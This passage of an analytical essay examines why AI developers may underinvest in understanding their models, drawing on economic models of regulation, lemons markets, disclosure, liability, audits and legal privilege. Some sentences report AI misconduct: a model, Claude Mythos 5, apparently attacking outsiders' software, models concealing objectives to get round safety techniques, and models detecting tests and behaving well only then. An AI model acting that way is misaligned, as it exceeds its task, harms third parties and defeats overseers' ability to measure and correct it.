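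In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces safety spending, whether it applies to the provider or the agencies, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a different conclusion. It also assumes that a general developer acts first and a specialist firm adapts the developer's model, but the two firms agree on how to share the revenue before either invests.

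In the simplest version of the model, revenue equals the safety of the final product, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer and the specialist share revenue equally and there is no regulation, the developer raises safety from zero to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.38. The developer can add no safety, knowing that the specialist will do all the work to meet the standard. The developer's profit then rises slightly, from 0.1875 to 0.19, while the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.046. The law therefore lowers the final product's safety from 0.50 to 0.38.

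Higher standards for both firms have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. A promise alone would not achieve this, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75. The developer would then earn only 0.125, so it would not risk going to 0.5. The law makes each firm's promise believable, which is why Laufer and colleagues suggest that companies may sometimes have commercial reasons to ask for regulation.

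The timing of the deal probably explains much of the disagreement with Tsoy. A developer that does less work keeps its full share if the firms divide the revenue in advance, but it earns a lower fee for a less safe model if they bargain after it has invested. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. Neither paper tests its predictions on real contracts, so the finding that rules can backfire is better read as a warning about badly placed rules than as a forecast.

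### The reward for releasing first

The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model makes a single decision at one moment, so the model omits the risk that a rival will release a product first. Anderson considers this risk central to the software industry for three reasons: a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, the first copy may cost millions to make while later copies cost almost nothing, and customers find it expensive to switch. Each of these helps an early leader stay ahead, so he regards the attitude of "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" as perfectly rational in many such markets.

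Security could also make a product less attractive during the race. A platform such as Windows needed outside programmers to write applications for it, and strict security made their work harder. Anderson and Moore describe companies that offered little protection while growing and added more once dominant, often in ways that made it harder for customers to leave. Microsoft later spent so heavily on security that it delayed Windows Vista. Moore points out that Microsoft did this without any threat of liability, though he accepts that its dominance may have made the spending easier.

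AI fits this account only in part. Developing a leading model has a very high fixed cost, but serving each customer also takes expensive computing. Customers may also find it easier to switch, since a business that uses a model over the internet can sometimes replace it with a competitor's by changing a little of its software. An early lead may therefore bring less lasting dominance than it did for Microsoft. But if the leading companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei says, an audit that takes several weeks uses up much of the lead. Bengio and colleagues also warn that delaying a release for more testing can mean losing market share to less cautious competitors.

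Delay can easily cost a developer more than the auditors do. Suppose that in the earlier example each dollar spent on studying the model also costs the developer a dollar in lost sales. The developer's most profitable level of spending then falls from $21.6 million to $12.4 million. If the customers buy a similar product from a rival, the rival gains most of what the developer loses, so the best level for society falls by much less and competition widens the gap between private and public interests.

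If all the developers delayed together, none would lose customers to the others. But each would do better still by continuing while the others waited, and outsiders would struggle to check whether a company was quietly continuing its research. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed, describes this problem. Governments may face it too if they believe other countries will not take similar precautions.

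American competition law adds another difficulty, because rivals that agree to hold back a product may be acting as a cartel. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, and the suit may fail, but it still gives company lawyers a reason to discourage talks about delaying releases.

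Amodei asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law for talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about much of the work. A company needs no rival's permission to audit its own model, and since 1984 American law has treated joint research more leniently than agreements to limit sales. The exemption matters more when companies want to agree on a delay to give auditors time to finish. Most of the competition experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every developer to complete certain checks before release would avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

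### Does better understanding pay for itself?

Developers also have selfish reasons to understand their models, as the investment in Goodfire suggests. An engineer who knows why a model makes a mistake may be able to correct it more cheaply, and a company that understands its model better might win the safety-critical work Amodei had in mind. If the commercial benefits are large enough, companies will fund the work without help from the law.

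Anderson and Moore describe a similar pattern in computer security. SSH and IPsec, which protect connections between computers, spread widely because each company that installed them benefited immediately. More secure systems for looking up internet addresses and directing traffic struggled because they offered little benefit until many others had adopted them. An interpretability tool that helps a developer fix its own product is more like SSH.

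Commercial benefits would narrow the gap but might not close it. Suppose that, in the original example, understanding the model could also bring the developer up to $200 million in product improvements, which increase with spending along the same curve as the reductions in harm. The developer now has $300 million at stake and spends $44.8 million, about twice as much as before. The best total also rises, to $99.5 million, because the improvements are valuable to society too. The developer's spending therefore rises from 24 per cent of the best total to 45 per cent. With $900 million of harm still falling on others, the developer would need about $4 billion of its own at stake to reach 90 per cent.

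Commercial interests also influence which questions a company investigates. A model that writes faulty code or refuses harmless requests loses customers every day, so its developer has good reason to find out why. A rare tendency to attack strangers' software may lose the company few sales until it causes a scandal. The investigators suspected that Claude Mythos 5's attacks came from training that favoured finishing tasks, and customers pay for models that finish tasks. Commercial pressure could therefore lead a company to study how to make its model more persistent before it studies when that persistence becomes dangerous. Customers will do little to correct this if they cannot tell how well a developer understands its model.

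A company that discovers a way to improve its models also has a commercial reason to keep it from competitors, even if it would help those competitors find dangerous faults in their own models. Some companies publish some of their tools, but outsiders cannot tell how much they have withheld.

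## Why do customers not pay more for a model that is better understood?

If customers paid more for a well-understood model, a developer could recover the cost of studying it from sales. The travel agencies in Tsoy's analysis similarly pay a higher fee for a safer model because accidents cost them money. But they know how much the provider has invested in safety when they negotiate. If they didn't, a provider charging a flat subscription would receive the same fee however much it invested, so a provider that cared only about profit would invest nothing.

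### Good cars and lemons

The economist George Akerlof explained the general problem in 1970 using the market for used cars. Anderson and Moore illustrate it in *The Economics of Information Security* with a town that has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 "lemons," worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which cars are which, but the buyers do not.

Suppose half the used cars for sale are worth $2,000, half are lemons worth $1,000, and buyers cannot tell them apart. Buyers will offer about $1,500, the average value. Owners of good cars will not sell at that price, so only lemons remain and the price falls to about $1,000. In what economists call a market for lemons, buyers will not pay for quality they cannot judge, so the better products disappear.

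Suppose each car is worth 10 per cent more to a buyer than to its owner. Selling all the good cars would make the town $10,000 better off, but buyers would offer no more than $1,650 for a random car, so the good cars would still go unsold. They would sell only if they made up at least 82 per cent of the cars, because a random car would then be worth at least $2,000 to a buyer. The town's loss grows with the number of good cars that go unsold, and would reach $16,200 with 81 good cars, just too few for them to sell.

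Anderson and Moore thought security software fitted this description. Vendors could claim their products were secure, but buyers had no reason to believe them. In a later paper, they compare two antivirus programs, one at $10 and a better one at $20. Customers who cannot tell the difference might as well buy the cheaper one. They add that security is sometimes "even worse than a lemons market", because the vendor does not know how secure its software is either.

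AI developers are often in that position. A car owner learns about the car's faults by driving it, but a developer has to pay to find many of its model's faults. Suppose an audit costs $20 million and would be worth $30 million to customers. If customers can't tell whether a developer did the audit, a developer that does it spends $20 million and earns nothing extra.

### What a buyer can find out

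The AI market as a whole has not collapsed in this way. Good models sell, often at high prices, because customers can judge much of what they are buying. Whether the lemons problem applies to a particular quality of a model depends on when, if ever, customers discover that quality.

Before buying, a business can compare models' prices, speeds, licence terms and test scores. In autumn 2026, for example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked leading models by how often they guess at facts instead of declining to answer. A developer that reduces guessing can therefore expect some customers to notice.

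Customers can see a model's other qualities by using it. Airbnb's AI assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). If the assistant often gave wrong answers about refunds, Airbnb would probably know within days.

Rare faults are much harder to notice. Suppose a model does serious damage once in every 100 million exchanges. At its rate of about 29 million exchanges a year, Airbnb would have a 75 per cent chance of a year without an incident. With a model ten times safer, the chance would be 97 per cent. Airbnb could therefore learn very little about which model it had from a year without an incident, and most customers have far fewer exchanges to judge from.

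A customer may also suffer harm without connecting it to the model. Bot Mutiny mentions research finding that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request referred to politically sensitive topics. If criminals broke in through that code a year later, the customer might reasonably blame one of its own programmers.

Sometimes customers do not know whose model they are using. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

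Customers find it even harder to judge how well a developer understands its model. They can't tell whether good behaviour might have come from careful investigation or from luck. Developers publish some of their audits, but they choose which ones and how much detail to include. They may also be unsure how much their own tests have missed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company said its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as a result.

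### What customers seem to reward

Anthropic has long argued that safety is good for business. Amodei told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and making models that appeal to large companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Anthropic also emphasized safety to investors on the cover of the prospectus it filed in October 2026, where it described its unusual legal structure as consistent with its commitment to "safety and responsibility".

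Amodei may well be right about reliability, but customers can judge most kinds of reliability by using a model. They could reward a developer for fewer everyday mistakes while paying nothing for knowledge of why the model makes them. Anthropic also seems less confident about the appeal of safety than the cover of its prospectus suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, to make the company sound like a normal business.

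Mowshowitz also links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models were less useful in practice than its rivals'. Revenue still rose by about 45 per cent in three months. He mentions other possible causes, including the season and problems with how long one model's data is kept, so this is only weak evidence that customers respond quickly to performance.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China reported that American businesses were adopting Chinese models because they were "inexpensive, customizable, and competitive with leading American systems". The models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither DoorDash nor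 Airbnb had paid the Chinese developers anything, so the developers could not have recovered the cost of an audit from either company.

The committees' Republican chairmen want American companies to stop relying on Chinese technology, and they describe their three main cases as illustrations. Their findings also do not show that the companies ignored risk. Airbnb could see the risk of sending customers' data directly to China and knew how to reduce it. It runs its Chinese models on servers in the United States, which, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes, greatly reduces that risk. A better test of whether customers value understanding would be a choice between two models with the same price and performance, one of them much better understood, but none of these companies faced that choice.

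Open weights also complicate the comparison because they give customers white-box access, which customers of closed models usually lack. A company with the right specialists could study a downloaded model itself. But it would still lack most of the developer's training records, and few companies that want a cheap customer support assistant will employ an interpretability team.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that a firm which pays for safety teams and adversarial testing "cannot command a premium for them". The paper also argues for independent certification, which is a reason to emphasise the market's failure. It cites surveys by the consultancy Bain and by IBM which found that companies investing in responsible AI can adopt AI faster. Faster adoption is a commercial benefit for companies that manage their own use of AI well, but it does not show that they would pay a developer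 more for explanations of its model.

Contracts suggest that customers ask for protection. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses, to keep up their sales. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers may demand extra contractual protections because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. In both cases the customer wants someone else to bear a loss, and an indemnity is useful for that even if nobody finds out why the model failed.

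### Remedies that work better for cars

Used-car sellers can prove quality, for example by offering a repair guarantee. In the example where buyers value cars 10 per cent more than their owners do, suppose a guarantee costs the seller an average of $100 for a good car and $1,300 for a lemon. If a guaranteed car sells for $2,200, the owner of a good car keeps $2,100, which is more than the car is worth to him. The owner of a lemon would keep only $900, but could get up to $1,100 without the guarantee. Buyers can therefore take the guarantee as evidence that the car is good.

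Customers can infer less from an AI company's indemnity. If every large supplier offers one to avoid losing sales, customers cannot use it to tell suppliers apart. A customer also has to show that the model caused the loss, which is difficult when the harm emerges late or involves several pieces of software. Other people harmed by the model are not party to the contract. A promise to pay for a catastrophe is worth no more than the money available to pay it, and Anthropic's prospectus warns that even the whole insurance industry might not have enough money to cover one.

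Reputation can give developers a reason to be careful without a contract, but only if customers see failures and know which developer is responsible. It works well for common mistakes. When mistakes are rare, a careless developer can go years without a known failure, and by then its customers may be using a different model. The House committees also point out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. A fault in that product may then never damage the original developer's reputation.

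A developer could instead do something expensive to show that it takes the problem seriously. The action proves quality only if it costs a good developer less than customers will pay for the reassurance and costs a bad developer more. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining does not meet that condition, because a delay would cost about as much for a developer that understood its models poorly as for one that understood them well. The delay is evidence that Anthropic was willing to give something up, but it is weak evidence of how well the company understands its models.

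Developers could give customers some evidence of a model's reliability by offering rewards for finding faults. Anderson and Moore describe the Mozilla Foundation's offer of $500 for each critical security flaw in its Firefox browser. If a large reward goes unclaimed, customers have some reason to think that flaws are hard to find. An AI developer could offer, say, $1 million for a repeatable case in which its model attacks an outsider's computer during ordinary work. The offer would cost little if the model never did this but could ruin the developer if it did so often. However, the reward would only uncover faults that outsiders could trigger, and an unclaimed reward would not show that the developer knew why its model behaved well.

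Certification is the most direct remedy, because an expert examines the product and tells buyers the result. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how much a simple label helps. They gave 330 people 30 decisions each about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. Participants could make each decision themselves or choose one of ten simulated AI systems to make it for them. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and lemons 15 per cent. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55 per cent of the time.

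Some participants saw a label showing whether each system had scored well for accuracy. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the lemons, which had done well in tests and would fail in real use. If λ is the share of systems that are lemons and β is the share of lemons with high scores, the chance that a high-scoring system is good is:

(1 − λ) / [(1 − λ) + βλ]

When six of the ten systems were lemons, a high-scoring system had a 67 per cent chance of being good. Choosing among the high scorers would give the right answer 65 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for choosing any system at random. The label therefore made using the AI better than working alone, when it would otherwise have been worse. When nine of the ten were lemons, a high-scoring system had only a 25 per cent chance of being good, and people would still do better on their own.

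Erlei and colleagues found that participants used the label well enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though it helped less when most systems were lemons. Without the label, participants improved only slightly with experience, even though they learned after every decision whether it had been right. Another group had enough information to identify the good system with certainty, but still let AI make only about 58 per cent of their decisions. Buyers may therefore fail to make full use of good information.

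The experiment cannot show how much people would pay for a better system, because it fixed the price of using AI. But it does show how strict a certifier would need to be if few developers understood their models well. If nine in ten systems were lemons, a certifier would have to label no more than about one lemon in 80 for buyers to be 90 per cent sure that a labelled system was good. Erlei and colleagues could decide which systems were good because they had created them, but there is no agreed test for how well a developer understands its model. A careless certifier can also make matters worse. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites research which found that websites with one privacy seal were less trustworthy than websites without it.

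### Buyers who can look under the bonnet

A bank buying an AI system has far more resources than someone buying a used car. It can test the system on its own records, employ specialists, negotiate the contract and refuse to pay if the system performs badly. A customer that can easily switch to another model also has some power to ask questions. DoorDash told the House committees that it could switch away from Chinese models almost immediately for most purposes, although replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

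Large buyers also have a reason to ask. Tomei and colleagues argue that uncertainty about AI's risks is a major barrier to its adoption by businesses, and use a standard formula for the value of a risky investment:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely returns might vary, and λ is now the buyer's dislike of risk. Suppose a bank expects to gain $10 million from an AI system, with σ at $6 million and λ at 0.5. The system is then worth $7 million to the bank. If better understanding of the model reduced σ to $2 million, the value would rise to $9 million, and the bank should be willing to pay up to $2 million more.

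That is a good reason to expect some demand, especially from banks and hospitals, where mistakes are expensive. But a bank would pay only if it believed the uncertainty had fallen, and it would need access to the developer's internal evidence to check. Its calculation also includes only its own gains and losses. Even a well-informed private buyer has little reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers, though a government buyer might have more.

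Insurers could do some of the checking for smaller customers. Anderson and Moore explain that insurers often send experts to examine a client's computer systems and management, and learn to price the risks better as claims accumulate. Tomei and colleagues describe owners of commercial buildings who got lower premiums for making improvements such as new roofs. An AI developer might similarly pay for an audit if it reduced the cost of insurance.

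But an insurer can inspect a roof much more easily than a neural network, and roofs in different towns rarely fail on the same day. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will almost certainly pay less than $25 million. If all the businesses use the same AI model, and it fails for either all of them or none, the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of owing $1 billion. Anderson and Moore saw correlated losses like these as one reason cyber insurance was slow to develop, and Tomei and colleagues expect AI insurers to face the same difficulty because so many products rely on the same few models.

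Unlike the buyers in Akerlof's town, insurers and large customers can require a developer to disclose any serious fault it knows about, and claim damages if it lies. But a developer that has never looked for such faults can truthfully say that it knows of none.

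## When is a firm better off not knowing?

Not looking for faults can protect a company legally as well as save it money. A company that discovers a fault may have to warn its customers, and its own report may become the best evidence against it in court. A rule that makes known faults more expensive therefore gives companies a reason to build safer products, but it can also discourage them from examining the products they already sell.

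### The value of keeping quiet

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse a market where many firms each sell a different product that may harm its buyers. A firm does not know at first how harmful its product is, but it can pay to find out, which costs some firms more than others. Buyers cannot see how harmful a product is or whether its maker has investigated. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm must publish whatever it learns. Under voluntary disclosure, it can publish only the good news. They first assume that firms never have to pay for the harm.

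An example with two possible levels of harm shows how much silence is worth to a firm. Suppose each buyer wants one unit of a product that costs nothing to make, and the most that buyers would pay for it if it were harmless is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The product's expected harm to each buyer is equally likely to be 0 or 0.8, so it averages 0.4. If buyers expect harm of h, only those who would pay at least p + h for a harmless version will buy at price p. The firm's profit is then p(1 − p − h), which reaches its maximum of (1 − h)²/4 when the price is (1 − h)/2.

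| Harm that buyers expect | Best price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that looks has an equal chance of earning 0.25 or 0.01, an average of 0.13. A firm that does not look earns 0.09, because buyers correctly assume average harm. Looking is therefore worth 0.04 to the firm.

Under voluntary disclosure, a firm with good news still earns 0.25, but one with bad news can stay silent. If buyers took silence to mean average harm, the silent firm would earn 0.09 instead of 0.01, and looking would be worth 0.08. Buyers will expect worse than average harm, though, because they know that some silent firms are hiding bad news. This makes looking more valuable, since a firm that never looked has no good news to disclose. Looking can never be worth more than 0.12, and if half the firms look, it will be worth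 about 0.098, because buyers will expect harm of about 0.53 from a silent firm.

Society benefits from knowing the harm because the right people then buy the product. If the price equals the cost of production, which is zero here, the total benefit to buyers is (1 − h)²/2. That averages 0.26 when buyers know the harm and is 0.18 when they do not, so the knowledge is worth 0.08. Under mandatory disclosure the firm gains only half of this, or 0.04. Polinsky and Shavell prove that the firm's share is always half when demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The firm would refuse to pay 0.05 for a worthwhile study if it had to publish the result, but would pay if it could keep the result secret.

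Letting firms stay silent is not necessarily better, because when a firm hides bad news, some people buy a product they would have avoided. Buyers also suspect silent firms of hiding something, so firms that never looked lose some sales that would have benefited both sides. Polinsky and Shavell give one example in which mandatory disclosure stops every firm from looking, and average welfare is 0.15, compared with 0.163 under voluntary disclosure. In another, the same firms look under either rule, and average welfare is 0.79 under mandatory disclosure and 0.70 under voluntary disclosure. They found no simple condition for telling which kind of case a regulator faces.

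Silence protects a firm with a bad result only while some of its competitors have not investigated their own products. If buyers knew that every firm had investigated, they would treat silence as an admission of a bad result. An AI developer with a worrying result can therefore stay silent and be taken for one that never investigated, which is easier when few developers investigate.

The model fits AI less well when the harm falls on strangers, because buyers will then pay much the same whatever the firm publishes.

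### Who pays if something goes wrong

The two disclosure rules have the same effect under strict liability. Buyers know that the firm will compensate them in full, so news about harm does not change what they will pay. The firm treats expected harm as a production cost. Its profit in the example is still 0.25, 0.09 or 0.01, and looking is worth 0.04 whether or not it must publish the result. Strict liability closes the gap between the rules because the firm no longer gains by staying silent, which leaves it with the smaller of the two incentives to look. But the price now reflects bad news, at 0.90 for the harmful product and 0.50 for the harmless one.

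The gap remains under a negligence rule. Polinsky and Shavell assume that courts set the standard of care correctly and that firms meet it to avoid paying damages. Buyers then bear whatever harm careful firms still cause, so a firm can still gain by hiding that harm.

The problem would also disappear if the government could order firms to carry out the right tests, because firms could not then respond to a disclosure rule by testing less. Making them publish the results would do only good. However, the government has to know which tests to order. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, for example, but not for a heavier one. Choosing tests is much harder for language models, since a model may detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason.

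In Polinsky and Shavell's model, knowledge affects only who buys the product. But knowledge can also help a firm decide which precautions to take, which Shavell (1992) examines in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises his conclusion that strict liability leads firms to learn as much as society would want, while the effect of a negligence rule depends on its details.

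Suppose a product has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, in which case it will cause $200 million of harm. A $30 million safeguard would prevent all of it. A firm that doesn't know whether its product is dangerous should go without the safeguard, because the expected harm is only $20 million. A firm that knows will buy the safeguard only if the product is dangerous, at an average cost of $3 million. Knowing is therefore worth $17 million to society, before subtracting the cost of finding out.

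| Rule | Firm's expected cost if it does not look ($ million) | If it looks | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| Negligence, judged by what the firm knew | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Negligence, where failing to look is itself careless | 20 | 3 | 17 |

If courts judge the firm only by what it knew, it would refuse even a free study. A firm that doesn't know about the danger acts reasonably when it skips the safeguard and owes nothing after an accident, while a firm that has found the danger must spend $30 million. Courts can correct this by asking whether the firm should have investigated, but then they must estimate what an investigation would have cost and revealed.

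Insurance can make ignorance attractive even under strict liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider people who dislike risk and can buy insurance at a price equal to their expected losses. Suppose no safeguard existed for the dangerous product. A firm that had not looked could insure itself for $20 million. If it looked first and the insurer knew the result, it would have a 90 per cent chance of paying nothing and a 10 per cent chance of paying $200 million. The average is the same, but a cautious firm would prefer the certain $20 million. Finding a fault is more attractive when the firm can act on it, but AI developers often cannot trace a fault to its cause, as the investigation of Mythos 5 showed.

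### When an explanation also helps the auditor

Regulatory audits create a similar dilemma. *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) models a firm whose algorithm may cause harm without the firm's knowledge, such as by treating loan applicants unfairly. The firm chooses how explainable to make the algorithm and how hard to work at preventing misconduct. An explainable algorithm is easier for the firm to correct, but it may also help an auditor spot harms the firm has missed.

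The firm wants the lowest possible total of three costs:

C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) m η(x) F

The first, C(x), is the cost of changing the algorithm's explainability, x, from its natural level, including any loss of accuracy. The second, Ψ(x, p), is the cost of achieving a probability p that the algorithm behaves properly. This cost falls as x rises. The third is the expected fine, which is the fine, F, multiplied by the probabilities of misconduct (1 − p), of an audit (m), and of the audit detecting the misconduct (η(x)).

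Suppose the chance of misconduct is 20 per cent, the regulator audits half of all firms, and the fine is $100 million. A more explainable algorithm would save the firm $2 million in compliance costs. If it also raised an audit's chance of detecting misconduct from 20 to 30 per cent, the expected fine would rise by $1 million, and the firm would still gain. If detection rose to 50 per cent, the expected fine would rise by $3 million, and the firm would do better with the opaque version.

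In the full model, the firm and the regulator respond to each other. The firm makes its algorithm more explainable than it would without any regulation only if:

(1 − p) × (η′/η) × (Ψₚ / −Ψₓ) < 1

Here 1 − p is again the chance of misconduct, and when it is low, the firm loses little by being open. The ratio η′/η is the proportional increase in detection from a little more explainability. Ψₚ is the cost of making proper behaviour slightly more likely, which is high if internal checks are expensive or misconduct is profitable. −Ψₓ is the saving in compliance costs from a little more explainability. The fine and the frequency of audits do not appear separately because the firm increases its compliance effort until Ψₚ equals mηF, the expected fine for misconduct.

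If explainability does not help the auditor (η′ = 0), audits always encourage it. If it helps the auditor a lot and saves the firm little, the firm makes its algorithm harder to understand than it would without audits. Lambin and Raizonville add that an overly strict regime can lead firms to do this. Society would want the algorithm to be easier to understand, because more effective audits benefit the public even though the firm only loses from them.

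In the worst case, the regulator would detect nothing by auditing the algorithm as it stands, so it carries out no audits, and the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance. Lambin and Raizonville suggest a legal minimum for explainability in this case, and also when openness would help the auditor so much that no firm would choose it. But the regulator would have to define and measure explainability, which is difficult even for algorithms simpler than language models.

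If firms must reveal how explainable their algorithms are, a regulator may take high explainability as a sign that a firm behaves well, and audit it less. But the regulator may instead audit the firm more, because an audit of an explainable algorithm is more likely to succeed. Firms that expect this "regulatory opportunism" will invest less in explainability. A regulator could avoid the problem by committing in advance not to audit firms more for having explainable algorithms, if firms believed the promise.

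Shifting the burden of proof to the firm would probably be more powerful, because a firm that had to prove its algorithm had behaved properly could no longer benefit from obscurity. Lambin and Raizonville say that this would give firms a much stronger incentive to make their algorithms explainable, though they do not model it. Anderson's comparison of cash machines offers some support, since fraud was lower where the bank had to prove its case. With AI, however, an honest developer may be unable to prove its innocence using existing methods.

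A language model developer has less control over explainability than the firm in this theoretical model, but it can decide how many training records to keep, whether to build interpretability tools, and what to show outsiders. An auditor without white-box access gains little from the developer's private research into activations, so that research does not increase the risk of a fine. Giving auditors more access improves their audits, but it may also make the developer more reluctant to discover things the auditors could find.

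### Investigations without reports

Cybersecurity offers a way to check whether firms avoid knowledge that could be used against them. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how an attacker broke into a company's systems.

The lawyers' main concern was privilege. Each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, but attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. A related rule protects material prepared for an expected lawsuit. After a break-in, a company's lawyers therefore often hire and direct the investigators themselves, hoping to keep the findings out of court.

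About half of the 23 lawyers interviewed normally told investigators not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. One investigator said that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". Lawyers also kept recommendations out of writing. One feared that investigators would list nine improvements, the client would make three, and one of the other six could have stopped the next attack.

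Some lawyers thought spoken advice was enough. The investigators mostly disagreed, and one pointed out that a client who has to block 7,000 internet addresses needs the list in writing. Technical staff also found it harder to get money for improvements when they could not show managers an outside expert's recommendation. Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company's security had been good, so the worst failures tended to be poorly documented.

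These companies did investigate, since they had to get the attacker out and restart their systems. The fear of lawsuits mainly affected what they wrote down and who saw it. Routine security checks done before any break-in might be a better test of whether companies avoid looking, because privilege rarely covers them. Most interviewees thought the legal risk from these checks was more theoretical than real, and far outweighed by the value of preventing an attack. Some lawyers still toned down the assessments or asked for them to stay in draft.

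The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Polinsky and Shavell's model does, namely that companies may look and then limit what they learn. In a large organisation, the result can be similar to not looking, because engineers cannot fix a problem they never hear about. However, interviews cannot show how common each practice is, and Schwarcz and colleagues did not measure whether companies without reports later suffered more break-ins.

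They propose a new privilege covering everything a company writes while responding to a break-in, including messages among its own technical staff. The company could share this material with insurers or regulators without losing the privilege. To keep companies accountable, the law would separately require them to preserve and disclose evidence about the attack. This requirement would go well beyond existing breach-notification laws, which require companies to disclose little about how a break-in happened.

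Courts have continued to give lawyers reasons for caution. Many of those interviewed had changed their practice after a 2020 ruling that Capital One, an American bank, had to give its investigators' report to the people suing it. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes a 2024 case in which Samsung weakened its claim to privilege by involving itself closely in an investigation and circulating the findings widely. Companies can still win such disputes by running two separate investigations, one for the lawyers and one for the business, as the retailer Target did in 2015.

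Debevoise says of the lawyers' investigation that "Remediation should not be part of that scope," and warns that sharing a report with technical teams makes privilege harder to claim. It calls the choice of investigators a "Catch-22" because those who already know the company's systems can respond faster, but the company may lose privilege because of their earlier work. The guide shows that the pressure Schwarcz and colleagues described still exists, though it comes from one law firm and doesn't show what the firm's clients do.

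### Halted research at Meta

The allegations against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, come closer to describing a decision not to find out. In 2020 the company worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happens when people stop using Facebook. According to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), internal documents reported that people who stopped for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. School districts suing Meta say the company then called off further work and did not publish the result.

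Meta says the study failed. People who have heard that social media is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and so report that they do. Meta's spokesman, quoted by LegalReader, said that Mercury began with a pilot to see whether the researchers could overcome this effect, and stopped because they could not. According to TechSpot, at least one researcher on the project disagreed and argued that the findings showed that Facebook caused some harm.

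Both accounts are plausible. Expectation effects can bias a week-long study in which participants know what they have given up. But Meta could have tried a better design, and it could have used the flaw as an excuse if it feared the answer. The school districts' filing is an allegation, and the public evidence does not establish why Meta stopped.

The clearest evidence that lawyers influenced research is about later work. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia examined four documents from 2022 and 2023 in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. The documents contained messages in which Meta's researchers passed on its lawyers' advice. Two described advice to remove the parts of research that showed Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. Another described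 lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk from lawsuits.

Williams ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold the documents. She relied on the crime-fraud exception, which removes protection from legal advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. But she found only probable cause, and expressly did not decide whether Meta had used the advice to commit misconduct. Meta said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

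In January 2026, two California courts disagreed with Williams about the same documents. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, quotes both rulings. The federal court found no evidence that Meta had destroyed the underlying research, and noted that versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state court held that privilege covers advice about the direction of future research unless the company destroys evidence or conceals it in a lawsuit.

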